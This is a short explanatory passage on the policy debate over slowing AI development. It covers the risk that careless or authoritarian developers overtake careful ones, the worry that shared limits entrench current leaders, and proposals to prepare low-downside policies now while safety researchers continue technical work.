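Restraint can also help the wrong competitors. If careful developers slow down and careless ones don't, the careless ones may build the most powerful systems. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build such systems first. A shared limit could also protect the current leaders by stopping newcomers from overtaking them with a better method.

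Fist and Khan propose preparing now, with policies that have few downsides if the danger proves exaggerated, and deciding later whether to slow down. Mowshowitz warns in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments cannot improvise cooperation in an emergency. They also have to use any time they gain to make AI safer. *On restraining ai development for the sake of safety* supports slowing down but rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work to campaign for it.
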